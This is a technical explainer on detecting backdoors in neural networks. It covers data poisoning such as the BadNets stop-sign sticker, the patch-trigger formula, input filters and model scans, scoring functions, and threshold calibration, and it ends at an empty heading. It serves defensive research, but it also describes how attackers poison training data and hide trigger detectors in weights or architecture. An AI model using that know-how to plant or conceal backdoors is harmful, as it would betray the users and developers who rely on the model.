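# Trigger-matching detectors for neural network backdoors

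## What is a trigger-matching detector?

A trigger-matching detector compares parts of a neural network's input with a stored pattern and raises an alarm when any part resembles the pattern closely enough. The idea comes from research on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a change to the input that activates the behaviour. On inputs without the trigger, a backdoored model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary examples will probably not notice the backdoor.

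Training a neural network is expensive, so many users pay an outside firm to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. Someone else then controls the training data, the training procedure or the model file, which gives attackers an opportunity to insert a backdoor.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced patch triggers, which are small marks in one part of an image, in *BadNets* (2017). Their network finds road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To plant the backdoor, they pasted a sticker about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs in some of the training images, changed those labels to speed limit, and trained the network on a mixture of altered and unaltered images. Researchers call this data poisoning. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs agree with the labels. In the altered images,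 the sticker is the only feature that reliably goes with the wrong label, so the network learns to associate it strongly with speed limits.

Gu and his co-authors tried three stickers as triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The three backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a baseline network with no backdoor, but the bomb version recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the baseline. In a variant designed to cause any misclassification, the backdoored network classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. The baseline classified 82.0% of them correctly, so the sticker does little harm without the backdoor. These stickers were added to the images digitally, but the team also tested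 one photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An attacker may need very few altered examples. In a test on handwritten digits, Gu and his co-authors succeeded when altered images made up 10% of the training set. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an attack on face recognition that worked more than 90% of the time with about one altered image in 10,000. Some attackers edit the weights directly instead of poisoning the data. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how a backdoor can also be built into the architecture, the fixed plan of operations that a network carries out whatever its weights are.

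### The formula for a patch trigger

In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote the act of applying a trigger as a formula that others have used ever since:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the original image, an array of colour intensities, and x' is the image with the trigger on it. The pattern p is an array of the same size that holds the colours of the trigger. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the image there. The multiplication is pixel by pixel.

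Suppose a dark pixel has brightness 0.2 and a white pattern has brightness 1. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel at 0.2, and a mask value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, giving 1. A mask value of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4, so the white shows faintly over the original. The stickers of 2017 correspond to a mask of only zeros and ones. Values in between produce blended triggers, such as a semi-transparent pair of glasses laid over a face.

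If a mask contains only zeros and ones, its sum is the number of pixels that the trigger covers. Wang et al. put a 4-by-4-pixel white square into road-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the mask sums to 16 out of a possible 1,024.

The formula is still in use. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to describe both patches and blended triggers. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) applies it to a printed patch on the floor of a robot's workspace. A single fixed patch proved unreliable under real conditions, so the attack draws its patches from a generator that produces many variants. Each triggered image still fits the formula, but no single p describes them all. The formula does not cover some other triggers, such as those that slightly bend the whole image without pasting anything on it.

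### Four steps

A detector that matches against a pattern turns the formula around. It starts from an image that may or may not carry the trigger, and tests whether some part of it looks like p. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the input into regions, for instance every window of pixels as large as the trigger.
2. Give each region x_r a matching score s(x_r, p), a number that rises with the resemblance between the region and the pattern.
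3. Combine the scores into one number, usually by keeping the largest.
4. Compare that number with a threshold t, and raise an alarm if it reaches t.

In one line:

D(x) = 1 if max over regions r of s(x_r, p) ≥ t, and D(x) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the pattern is the white square of 4 by 4 pixels and the image measures 32 by 32. A window that moves one pixel at a time has 29 positions across and 29 down, or 841 regions in total. Suppose also that the score is the share of white pixels in the window, although better scores exist. A window over grey asphalt scores 0. The window over the sticker, with one pixel lost to glare, scores 15/16, or about 0.94. If the threshold is 0.9, the detector raises an alarm.

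The maximum works well here because the trigger fills one small part of the image and the defender does not know which part. In an average over 841 windows, hundreds of low scores would outweigh the one high score. But with the maximum, any single window can cause a false alarm. If one clean window in 10,000 reached the threshold, a clean image with 841 windows could cause a false alarm up to about 8% of the time.

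The white square has a more obvious weakness, since a white lorry would also set off the alarm. Bober-Irizar and colleagues had the same problem when designing an attack in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). The first recogniser they built into a model could respond to any white area of 3 by 3 pixels. Their improved version scores each such area for both white and black pixels, so it responds to a checkerboard but not to a plain white area.

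Regions can differ in size as well as position. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) takes pictures of real objects and finds the position and scale at which each one best fits an estimate of the trigger. It measures fit by the sum of squared pixel differences, so the smallest distance, rather than the highest score, marks the best match. The method then pastes each object onto test images at the chosen position and counts how often the network gives the wrong answer. It selects the object that causes the most wrong answers as the recovered trigger.

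### Three things called detectors

Researchers use the word "detector" for an input filter, a model scan, or a part of the backdoored model. Evidence about one rarely applies to the others.

An input filter is a defender's program that checks each input while the model is in use. Guo and colleagues write it as Det(x), a yes-or-no decision about one input x, and note that it must be fast because a self-driving car cannot wait long for a road sign to be classified. Wang and colleagues judged it hard to scan inputs for an unknown trigger, since a trigger can take any shape and may be only a few pixels in a corner. To match inputs against a trigger, the defender therefore needs either one that somebody has already identified or an estimate from trigger inversion, which searches for a small input change that forces a chosen output.

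A detector can use an estimated trigger to compare network responses instead of pixels. The filter in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021) pastes the estimated pattern onto clean images from every class except the attacker's target, and records how the network's deep layers respond. When the network assigns a new image to the target class, the filter finds the class whose responses best match those of the image. If the best match is a non-target class with the pattern added, the filter treats the image as triggered. It uses this best match instead of a threshold.

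A model scan checks whether a model contains a backdoor. Guo et al. write this as Det(F), where F is the model. Popovic et al. describe the usual situation, in which a developer receives a model from a third party, has a few clean samples, and must decide whether the model has a backdoor before anyone relies on it. The developer has no triggered inputs, so the scan starts without a known trigger pattern. Popovic et al.'s method searches for a trigger and flags the model if it finds one that is effective enough. That trigger also gives the defender an estimate of the pattern.

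Other scans apply the maximum and the threshold to the model rather than to an input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) takes the largest value of a score over a scanned window and sets the threshold at the largest value that clean models produced. This method flagged every backdoor in the paper, but it also falsely flagged two clean models, which scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The only unusual thing about these two models was their learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step and was a quarter of the usual value.

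The attacker creates the built-in trigger detector, which any backdoored model needs to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary design in which one network classifies inputs normally, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first. In their attack, the customer fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a network and must train the existing weights to perform the same function. They found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the backdoored road-sign network that were active only when the trigger sticker was present. In the backdoors that Langford and colleagues built, the detector is a separate set of operations in the architecture and has no weights that later training could change.

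| | What it examines | When it runs | Does it hold a pattern? | Who knows the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | One input at a time | While the model is in use | Only if the defender has a known trigger or an estimate | The attacker exactly, the defender perhaps roughly |
| Model scan | The whole model | Usually before use | Not at the start; some scans produce an estimate | The attacker, and the defender after a successful search |
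| Built-in trigger detector | Every input to the model | Whenever the model runs | Yes, in the weights or the architecture | The attacker |

The last row needs a qualification for backdoors that come from poisoned data. The attacker knows the sticker, but training determines what the neurons respond to. Wang and her co-authors recovered triggers that worked at least as well as the originals but differed somewhat in shape and colour. They suggest that a model may not learn the exact trigger. If so, nobody, including the attacker, has a written copy of the pattern the model uses.

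### Error rates

The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that it flags. For a detector that scans models, the rates are the shares of clean and backdoored models that it flags. Guo and his co-authors use the terms true positive rate, which is the detection rate, and true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate.

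A filter can have a high detection rate and a low false positive rate and still raise mostly false alarms when few inputs carry the trigger. For example, if 10 of 10,000 inputs carry the trigger, a filter with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% flags about 10 triggered inputs and about 100 clean ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is genuine.

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on whether one counts models or labels. In 2019 Wang and her co-authors tested their scan on six backdoored models and the clean originals, and it classified every model correctly. The scan also flags suspicious output labels, and it wrongly flagged 23 in one face-recognition model and one in another.

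The attack success rate, which measures the backdoor rather than the detector, is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's output. Popovic and colleagues note that most attacks aim for more than 95%. Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, while Popovic and colleagues include them. With ten equally common classes and an otherwise flawless classifier, a trigger that does nothing scores 0% if those images are excluded and 10% if they are included. The difference disappears as the rate approaches 100%. For tasks other than classification, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, count any misbehaviour the attacker wanted as a success, such as a pedestrian detector missing a person.

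A defender who uses a filter cares about how many triggered inputs pass it and still activate the backdoor. If the filter catches 90% of triggered inputs and the backdoor succeeds on 97%, multiplying the 10% that pass by 97% gives 9.7% of triggered inputs that still work. The true figure could well be lower, because a trigger that the filter misses, such as a badly printed sticker, may also fail to activate the backdoor.

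### Perfect, imperfect and faint detection

Langford and colleagues call a detector perfect if it returns one fixed value, "pos", on every input with the trigger (the set X⁺) and another, "neg", on every other input (the set X⁻). Any other detector is imperfect. The definition covers detectors that read the raw input and detectors that read some representation of it from inside a network. A faint detection is an output close but not equal to "pos" or "neg".

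The rule D(x) above returns only 0 or 1, but the score before the threshold can be small without being zero. This matters most in built-in detectors that pass the score straight to the rest of the model, because a small score on clean inputs then disturbs the normal computation. Langford and her co-authors measured the effect by adding such detectors to an image classifier that was 92.96% accurate. An average error of 0.01 made no visible difference. At 0.1, accuracy fell to 90.76% in one design and did not fall in two others. On this one network and dataset, accuracy alone would have given a user little evidence of the detector.

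Even a perfect detector can raise an alarm when there is no attack. If a clean photograph happens to contain the exact patch in the right place, pasting the trigger onto it changes nothing, so the photograph already belongs to X⁺. Attackers in the early experiments chose triggers that avoided such coincidences. Gu and colleagues put their mark in a corner that was dark in every clean digit image, and Wang and colleagues used a white square that did not occur naturally in their data.

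## How is a region scored against the pattern?

Counting white pixels was enough to score the 4-by-4 white square, but most triggers contain some structure, and a camera changes the brightness, sharpness and size of whatever it photographs. The score a detector uses determines which of these changes will make it miss a trigger.

### Five scores

Let x_i be the i-th pixel of the region, p_i the corresponding pixel of the pattern, and m_i the mask's value at that pixel. There are n pixels, every sum Σ runs over all of them, and x̄ and p̄ are the average pixel values of the region and the pattern.

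| Score | Formula | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if x_i = p_i for every i, otherwise 0 | Check only pixels where m_i > 0 |
| Count of mismatches | Number of pixels where x_i and p_i differ by more than a tolerance e | Count only pixels where m_i > 0 |
| Sum of squared differences | Σ (x_i − p_i)² | Σ m_i² (x_i − p_i)² |
| Raw correlation | Σ x_i p_i | Σ m_i² x_i p_i |
| Normalised cross-correlation | Σ (x_i − x̄)(p_i − p̄) / √(Σ (x_i − x̄)² · Σ (p_i − p̄)²) | Put m_i² inside each sum, and weight the averages x̄ and p̄ by m_i |

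*Object Detection*, a documentation page for the common image-processing library OpenCV, gives the masked formulas for squared differences and both correlations. Squaring the mask makes no difference when it holds only zeros and ones, but a pixel with a mask value of 0.5 gets a quarter of the weight of a fully covered one.

Exact match suits discrete symbols, such as the tokens of a text. It works poorly on photographs, because compressing the file can change a pixel slightly and turn the score from 1 to 0. Mismatch counts and squared differences are distances, so a detector must reverse their sign before looking for a maximum. Normalised cross-correlation always lies between −1 and 1.

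Squared differences and raw correlation are closely related, as Lewis, in *Fast Normalized Cross-Correlation*, shows by multiplying out the square:

Σ (x_i − p_i)² = Σ x_i² − 2 Σ x_i p_i + Σ p_i²

The term Σ p_i² is the same for every region. If Σ x_i², the region's energy, also stays about the same across the image, the region with the smallest squared difference has the largest raw correlation. In real photographs the energy varies a lot, for example between a dark road and a bright sky, so the two scores can give different best matches.

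### A worked checkerboard

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* uses a 3-by-3 checkerboard as its trigger, in images whose values run from −1 (black) to +1 (white). Suppose the corners and centre are white, so five cells are +1 and four are −1. The table shows how five regions score against this pattern with a mismatch tolerance of 0.1.

| Region | Mismatched cells | Squared difference | Raw correlation | Normalised score |
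|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Faint copy, 0.5p + 0.2 | 9 | 2.41 | 4.7 | 1 |
| One black cell turned white | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0.79 |
| Two black cells turned white | 2 | 8 | 5 | 0.60 |
| All white | 4 | 16 | 1 | Undefined |

In the faint copy, the white cells are 0.7 and the black cells are −0.3. Its raw correlation is 5 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.7, and its squared difference is 5 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.7² = 2.41. The region with one wrong cell has an average of 1/3, and the pattern has an average of 1/9. The numerator of the normalised formula is 7 − 9 × 1/3 × 1/9 = 6.67, and the denominator is √(8 × 8.89) = 8.43. The region's score is therefore 0.79.

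Raw correlation scores the trigger with two wrong cells at 5 and the faint but intact trigger at 4.7, so a threshold of 5 would catch the damaged trigger and miss the intact one. The energy term causes this, because it is 9 for every region made only of +1 and −1 but 2.81 for the faint copy.

The scale of the pixel values also affects the score. If black is 0 instead of −1, the exact checkerboard and a plain white region both have a raw correlation of 5, because pixels under the pattern's zeros add nothing to the sum.

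Squared difference ranks the faint copy correctly here, but it can rank a blank region above a damaged copy of the pattern. A mid-grey region with every cell at 0 has a squared difference of 9, and a checkerboard with three wrong cells has 12, so any threshold high enough to accept the damaged checkerboard also accepts the blank region.

The normalised score of the all-white region is 0 divided by 0. *Normalized Cross Correlation* (aconz2, 2026), a blog post about programming the formula, describes the same problem in patches that are almost entirely white or black, where the divisor is tiny. A tiny divisor is arguably worse than zero because it can turn invisible noise into high scores. If each cell of a flat grey region randomly takes one of two adjacent brightness levels, the region has a 1 in 512 chance of forming a very faint checkerboard that matches the pattern perfectly and scores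 1. A detector should therefore use the normalised score only for regions with some minimum contrast.

A plain white square has no variation either, so the trigger that Wang and colleagues put on road signs has no normalised score. A defender could extend the pattern to include some of the surroundings, if those are predictable, or use squared differences. OpenCV also offers a version that divides by the energies without subtracting the averages. It gives 0.93 for the faint checkerboard and 0.11 for the all-white region. But when the pattern is a white square and black is 0, it gives 1 for every evenly lit surface, however dark, except a fully black one.

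### What each score tolerates

Suppose a region starts as an exact copy of the pattern, and then something changes it.

| Score | Brightness rises by b | Contrast changes by a factor a | Noise with variance σ² | Something covers part of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Count of mismatches | No change if b is within e | No change while each pixel stays within e | No change while each pixel stays within e | At most one mismatch per covered pixel |
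| Squared differences | Rises by n b² | Rises by (1 − a)² Σ p_i² | Rises by n σ² on average | Rises with the covered area |
| Raw correlation | Changes by b Σ p_i | Changes by the factor a | No change on average | Usually falls |
| Normalised cross-correlation | No change | No change if a is positive | Falls | Falls |

Collins states in course slides that normalised cross-correlation exactly compensates for a linear change of intensity. Subtracting the average removes the offset b, and dividing by the length removes the scale factor a. The compensation is no longer exact when strong light pushes pixels to their maximum value, because those pixels then have the same value whatever the pattern was.

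Blended triggers are harder to match using squared differences. Under the patch formula, a triggered pixel differs from the pattern by (1 − m)(x − p), where m is the mask value, x is the original pixel and p is the pattern pixel. With a mask value of 0.25, three quarters of the original difference remains. Weighting the score by the mask does not correct for this, because it only changes how much each pixel counts. Normalised cross-correlation works well if the background is plain, but a textured background acts as noise.

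None of the five scores on its own tolerates a shift in the pattern. The search over regions handles whole-pixel shifts, but a photographed sticker rarely lines up with the pixel grid. If a checkerboard on a grey background moves half a pixel to the right, most of its pixels average one white and one black cell and turn grey. The best raw correlation over all windows falls from 9 to 1.5, and the best normalised score falls to 0.57. For a white square of the same size, the same shift lowers the best raw correlation only from 9 to 7.5.

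A change of size is just as damaging. If the checkerboard appears at twice its stored size, no window has a raw correlation above 1, which is also the score of a plain white region. Lewis lists size, rotation and perspective as the changes that normalised cross-correlation does not handle. The usual remedy is to repeat the search with the pattern at several sizes and angles, which takes more time.

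*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* tested its search over position and size on 50 backdoored models. The overlap between the recovered object and the true trigger, measured as shared area divided by combined area, averaged 0.50, compared with 0.38 for a search that tried objects without an estimate of the trigger. In 92% of the models, the recovered object fooled the network on more than 80% of images, but in only 74% of the models was an object of the right type and colour among the top five candidates. A backdoor can evidently respond to objects that look somewhat different from its trigger, and an overly strict score would miss them.

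*Template Matching with Deformable Diversity Similarity* (2016) points out that partial cover is a problem for both squared differences and normalised cross-correlation because they penalise every pixel of the pattern. *Best-Buddies Similarity* (2016) instead breaks the region and the pattern into points and counts the pairs in which each point is the other's nearest match, so a covered part adds no pairs. Gao and Spratling (2020) say in *Robust Template Matching via Hierarchical Convolutional Features from a Shape Biased CNN* that this method may fail when the pattern is very small compared with the image. This is a serious drawback for backdoor detection because patch triggers are usually small.

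### The matched filter

Raw correlation looks like a poor choice so far, but there is one setting in which no other score beats it. Suppose that a region holds the pattern at strength a, plus noise:

x_i = a p_i + n_i

The noise is white if it has the same variance σ² at every pixel and the noise at one pixel gives no information about the noise at another. It is Gaussian if its values follow a bell curve. A linear score multiplies each pixel by a weight w_i and adds the results. The trigger then contributes a Σ w_i p_i to the score, and the noise contributes a random amount with variance σ² Σ w_i². The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two:

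a² (Σ w_i p_i)² / (σ² Σ w_i²)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ w_i p_i)² is never larger than Σ w_i² · Σ p_i², and the two are equal only when the weights are proportional to the pattern. The best possible ratio is therefore a² Σ p_i² / σ². Raw correlation, which uses the pattern itself as the weights, reaches this ratio. Engineers call it the matched filter, and radar operators use it to find the echo of a known pulse.

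For the checkerboard with a = 1 and σ = 1, the matched filter has a ratio of 9. A score that adds up only the five white cells has a ratio of 5, and a score that uses only the centre cell has a ratio of 1.

This result requires white noise but not Gaussian noise. If the noise is also Gaussian, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the region is with the trigger than without it) equals (a Σ x_i p_i − a² Σ p_i² / 2) / σ². This expression depends on the pixels only through the raw correlation. The Neyman–Pearson lemma therefore implies that no score of any kind has a higher detection rate than the raw correlation at the same false positive rate. The guarantee applies to a single region at a known position.

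Unlike white noise, natural images have strongly correlated neighbouring pixels. Lewis gives 0.95 as a typical correlation, so a pixel's neighbour predicts most of its brightness, and a better score can use that prediction. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a background brightness variance of 1, and a trigger brightens the left one by 1 and leaves the right one unchanged. Raw correlation uses only the left pixel and has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. If the score also subtracts 0.95 times the right pixel, the signal stays at 1 but the variance drops to 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the ratio rises to about 10.

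In general, the best weights are R⁻¹p, where R is the covariance matrix of the background pixels. Lewis notes that for typical images, the best filter to apply before correlating is roughly a Laplacian, which brings out edges and fine detail by comparing each pixel with those around it.

The same arithmetic shows why a fine checkerboard is easier to find in a natural scene than a plain block is. With raw correlation against this background, the ratio is 40 for a pair of pixels at +1 and −1, but about 1 for a pair at +1 and +1. In white noise, both ratios would be 2. The checkerboard loses its advantage if the camera blurs it.

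Opaque stickers also depart from the model, because they replace the background instead of adding to it. The noise in a stickered region comes from the camera and the lighting, while the scores of clean regions depend on the scene, so a defender cannot describe both with one σ.

### Scores on learned features

A detector can compare features instead of pixels. Features are the numbers that a layer of a trained neural network computes from each part of an image. Early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, and later layers to more abstract properties, such as what an object is. The detector passes the image and the pattern through the same network and applies one of the scores above to the resulting features.

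Comparing features instead of pixels helps because features change less when an object's appearance changes. *Learning Accurate Template Matching with Differentiable Coarse-to-Fine Correspondence Refinement* (2023) reports that pixel-based scoring gets much worse with cluttered backgrounds, blur or large deformations. *Deep Learning Improves Template Matching by Normalized Cross Correlation* (2017) reports that combining normalised cross-correlation with a trained network reduced false matches in an image-alignment task.

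Gao and Spratling compared matching on pixels with matching on features. In 305 pairs of video frames, they took an object from one frame and searched for it in the other, which was 20 or 30 frames away. Most of the methods they tried did better on features from an image classifier than on colours. Combining early and late layers gave the best results. With good features, plain normalised cross-correlation came close to the best method and beat three more complicated ones, so the choice of features may matter more than the choice of score.

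These tests measured how well a method locates an object known to be in the image. A trigger detector mostly sees images without triggers, so it also needs low scores on clean images, which the tests did not measure. Triggers can also be much smaller than the objects in the harder of the two test sets, which covered about 1,600 pixels on average, a hundred times the area of a 4-by-4 trigger. Gao and Spratling suggest that later layers did worse on that set because the network shrinks the image by up to 16 times in each direction, which makes small patterns harder to tell apart. At that reduction, a 4-by-4 trigger is a quarter as wide as one cell of the layer's output.

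A detector cannot use detail that the network has discarded. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* applies its built-in detector to the original image because several layers with unknown weights may leave no reliable sign of the trigger. A defender who takes features from the suspect model also faces the risk that the attacker trained them.

Feature scores can also be hard to interpret. Popovic and colleagues compared the textures of real triggers with those of triggers produced by their scan, using the cosine similarity (the uncentred form of normalised correlation) between lists of 4,096 features. The produced textures were closer to the real ones than random textures were. But for one set of road-sign models, the similarity was only 0.034 for produced textures and 0.013 for random ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A defender might be able to conclude from such a score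 that an estimate is better than chance, but it would be a weak basis for an alarm.

A network can also learn the whole score from examples. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to recognise a chosen object at varying positions and sizes, and tested it on photographs from 30 users. It found 89.3% of the triggers, and 97.4% of its alarms were genuine. The share of genuine alarms would be lower where triggers are rare. A learned score needs many training images of the trigger, real or simulated, whereas correlation needs one copy.

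### Sliding the pattern over the image

To score every window, the detector places the pattern at each position (u, v) and computes

S(u, v) = Σ x(u + i, v + j) p(i, j)

where the sum runs over the pattern's rows i and columns j. Mathematicians would call this a convolution with the pattern turned through 180 degrees, and deep-learning software calls it a convolution without the turn. The whole detector is then one convolution, one maximum and one comparison with the threshold. Image networks already consist largely of such operations, so a backdoored model can contain a matching detector without any unusual parts.

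For an image of M by M pixels and a pattern of N by N, Lewis counts about N²(M − N + 1)² multiplications and as many additions. A 4-by-4 pattern on a 32-by-32 image needs 13,456 multiplications per colour channel, which is trivial for any modern processor. For large patterns, it is faster to use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves and turns the sliding sum into a single multiplication per wave. Lewis estimates that this method takes 12 M² log₂ M multiplications. That is about 61,000 in the small example, more than the direct method needs. With a 64-by-64 pattern on a 256-by-256 image, the Fourier method takes about 6 million multiplications, while the direct method takes about 153 million.

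Normalised cross-correlation also needs the average and energy of every window, and Lewis reduces this work in two steps. First, subtracting the pattern's average in advance makes its values add up to zero, so the window's average cancels from the numerator and a plain convolution can compute it. Second, the method builds two tables of running totals for the denominator, one of the pixels and one of their squares. Four entries from a table give the total for any window. Briechle and Hanebeck, who use the same kind of tables, note that the amount of computation for the denominator no longer depends on the size of the pattern.

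Lewis developed the method for visual effects in *Forrest Gump*, where it cut the time to track a feature through 896 frames from 15 hours to 1.7 hours on a 100 MHz processor. Most of the computation today comes from searching over sizes and angles, since ten sizes and twelve angles require 120 searches.

### Maximum, mean or sum

Averaging raw correlations over all the windows dilutes the trigger and also discards the arrangement of the pixels. Away from the borders of the image, the sliding pattern multiplies each pixel by each of its cells exactly once, so the scores add up to (Σ p) × (Σ x), the pattern's total times the image's total. The mean is this sum divided by the number of windows. A grey image with a checkerboard on it and a grey image with one white pixel both have a total of 1, so they get the same mean score.

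A sum of the scores can carry information about the pattern only if each score first goes through a nonlinear function, such as squaring or a threshold. Even then, a single small trigger has little effect on the sum. Suppose that 900 clean windows have independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the window with the trigger scores 9 above their average. The trigger moves the mean by 0.01, while chance alone moves it by about 0.03. The largest of the 900 clean scores would typically be only a little more than 3 above the average, so the trigger's score stands out clearly. Real windows overlap and their scores are not independent, so the figures would differ, but the trigger would still be easier to detect from the largest score than from the mean.

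A theoretical argument also supports using the maximum score. If exactly one trigger is present in white Gaussian noise and every position is equally likely, the best test averages the likelihood ratios across positions. Each ratio grows exponentially with the raw correlation. With σ = 1/3 and a full-strength trigger, one extra point of correlation multiplies the ratio by about 8,100. The position with the largest score therefore almost always accounts for most of the average, so using only the maximum works nearly as well.

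The sum is the better choice when the trigger is spread thinly over the whole image. Suppose a faint texture repeats in 100 regions and raises each score by one standard deviation. The sum rises by 100, which is ten times its standard deviation of 10. The maximum rises only from about 2.5 to about 3.5, a little over two of its standard deviations. A defender who does not know whether the trigger is one patch or several could average the few highest scores. This average is slightly worse than the maximum for a single patch and worse than the sum for a texture that covers everything.

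## How is the threshold set?

The white-square detector raised its alarm at a score of 0.9, which was an arbitrary choice. A lower threshold catches more damaged and badly lit triggers but also causes more false alarms. How well a defender can balance the two depends on whether they have scores for triggered inputs or only for clean ones.

### With scores for clean and triggered inputs

Let p₀(s) be the probability density of the score s on clean inputs, and p₁(s) its density on triggered inputs. The likelihood ratio is

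Λ(s) = p₁(s) / p₀(s)

Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever Λ(s) is at least c, and its false positive rate is a. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the score has a higher detection rate without also having a higher false positive rate. Adding a score value s to those that cause an alarm raises the false positive rate by p₀(s) and the detection rate by p₁(s). The defender therefore gets the most detections for a given false positive rate by first adding the values with the largest ratio of p₁(s) to p₀(s), that is, in decreasing order of Λ(s).

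For example, suppose that scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for clean inputs and 3 for triggered ones. The likelihood ratio is then Λ(s) = exp(3s − 4.5). It rises with s, so a threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio.

| False positive rate | Threshold on s | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 91% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% |
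| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% |

If Λ does not rise with the score, a single threshold is not the best rule. For instance, faded stickers might all have a raw correlation of about 5, while a high-contrast railing occasionally reaches 8. The best detector would then flag scores near 5 but not the highest scores.

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) builds an approximate likelihood ratio from two altered copies of the suspect model. It briefly trains the first copy on clean images with deliberately wrong labels, so the copy loses its ability to do the normal task but keeps the backdoor. It trains the second copy on clean images with correct labels, which preserves the normal task and weakens the backdoor. The suspect model assigns each input to a class, and the filter divides the second copy's confidence in that class by the first copy's. Low ratios are suspicious because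 the second copy's confidence is the numerator. If a triggered image gets a confidence of 0.1 from the second copy and 0.9 from the first, the ratio is 0.11. An ordinary image with confidences of 0.95 and 0.05 has a ratio of 19.

Xie and colleagues justify this rule with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, provided that the confidences are accurate, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions a copy makes with 80% confidence are correct. They concede that they cannot ensure this in practice. The ratio also measures only how well each copy accounts for the class label, not how unusual the image itself is.

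The filter was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a trigger called WaNet that slightly warps the whole image. The filter rated a randomly chosen triggered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 99.7% of the time. At one threshold, it caught over 97% of triggered images and flagged under 1% of clean ones. A defender could find that threshold using clean images alone, but would need triggered images to learn that it catches over 97% of them.

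### With clean scores only

Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023), treat backdoor detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that an input comes from the clean distribution. The alternative is only that it does not, because the defender does not know what triggered inputs look like. They point out that nobody can prove anything about the detection rate without some assumption about triggered inputs. The defender can still control the false positive rate, because it depends only on clean inputs.

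The natural approach is to score some clean inputs and set the threshold at a high quantile, such as the value that 99% of the scores fall below. In a small sample, the exact rank matters. Conformal calibration is a statistical method that determines it:

1. Score n clean inputs that played no part in building the detector.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − a, where a is the target false positive rate, and round up to get k.
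4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm only for scores above it.

If a new clean input comes from the same source as the other n, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks. The score is above the threshold for n + 1 − k of these ranks, so the false positive rate is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most a.

For a target of 1% and 99 clean scores, k is 100 × 0.99 = 99, so the threshold is the largest clean score. With 50 clean scores, k is 51 × 0.99 = 50.49, which rounds up to 51, and there is no 51st score. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold to infinity in this case, so the detector never raises an alarm. Kou, Hou and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested their detector with only 100 calibration examples. They used half of these for another part of the method, and the remaining 50 were enough for a target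 of 1/51, or about 2%, but not 1%. In general, a target of *a* needs at least 1/*a* − 1 clean scores, which is 19 for 5% and 999 for 0.1%.

More data does not always bring the false positive rate closer to the target. The rate is exactly 1% with 99 scores and falls to 0.5% with 198. With 199 it returns to 1%, because the threshold moves from the largest score to the second largest.

The same rule can be written as a p-value. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) calculates it by counting the calibration scores at least as extreme as the new one, adding one, and dividing the total by n + 1. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at most a. With 50 clean scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, which again rules out a 1% target.

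Tied scores can also keep the detector from flagging anything. The share of white pixels in a 4-by-4 window can take only 17 values. If more than about 1% of clean images contain an all-white window, the threshold will probably be 1, and no score can exceed it. Kou and colleagues saw this happen with SCALE-UP, an earlier input filter that they adapted for comparison. Its threshold equalled the highest possible score, so it flagged no inputs, clean or triggered. Also flagging scores equal to the threshold would catch the white square, but the false positive rate could then exceed the target.

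### How far the real rate can vary

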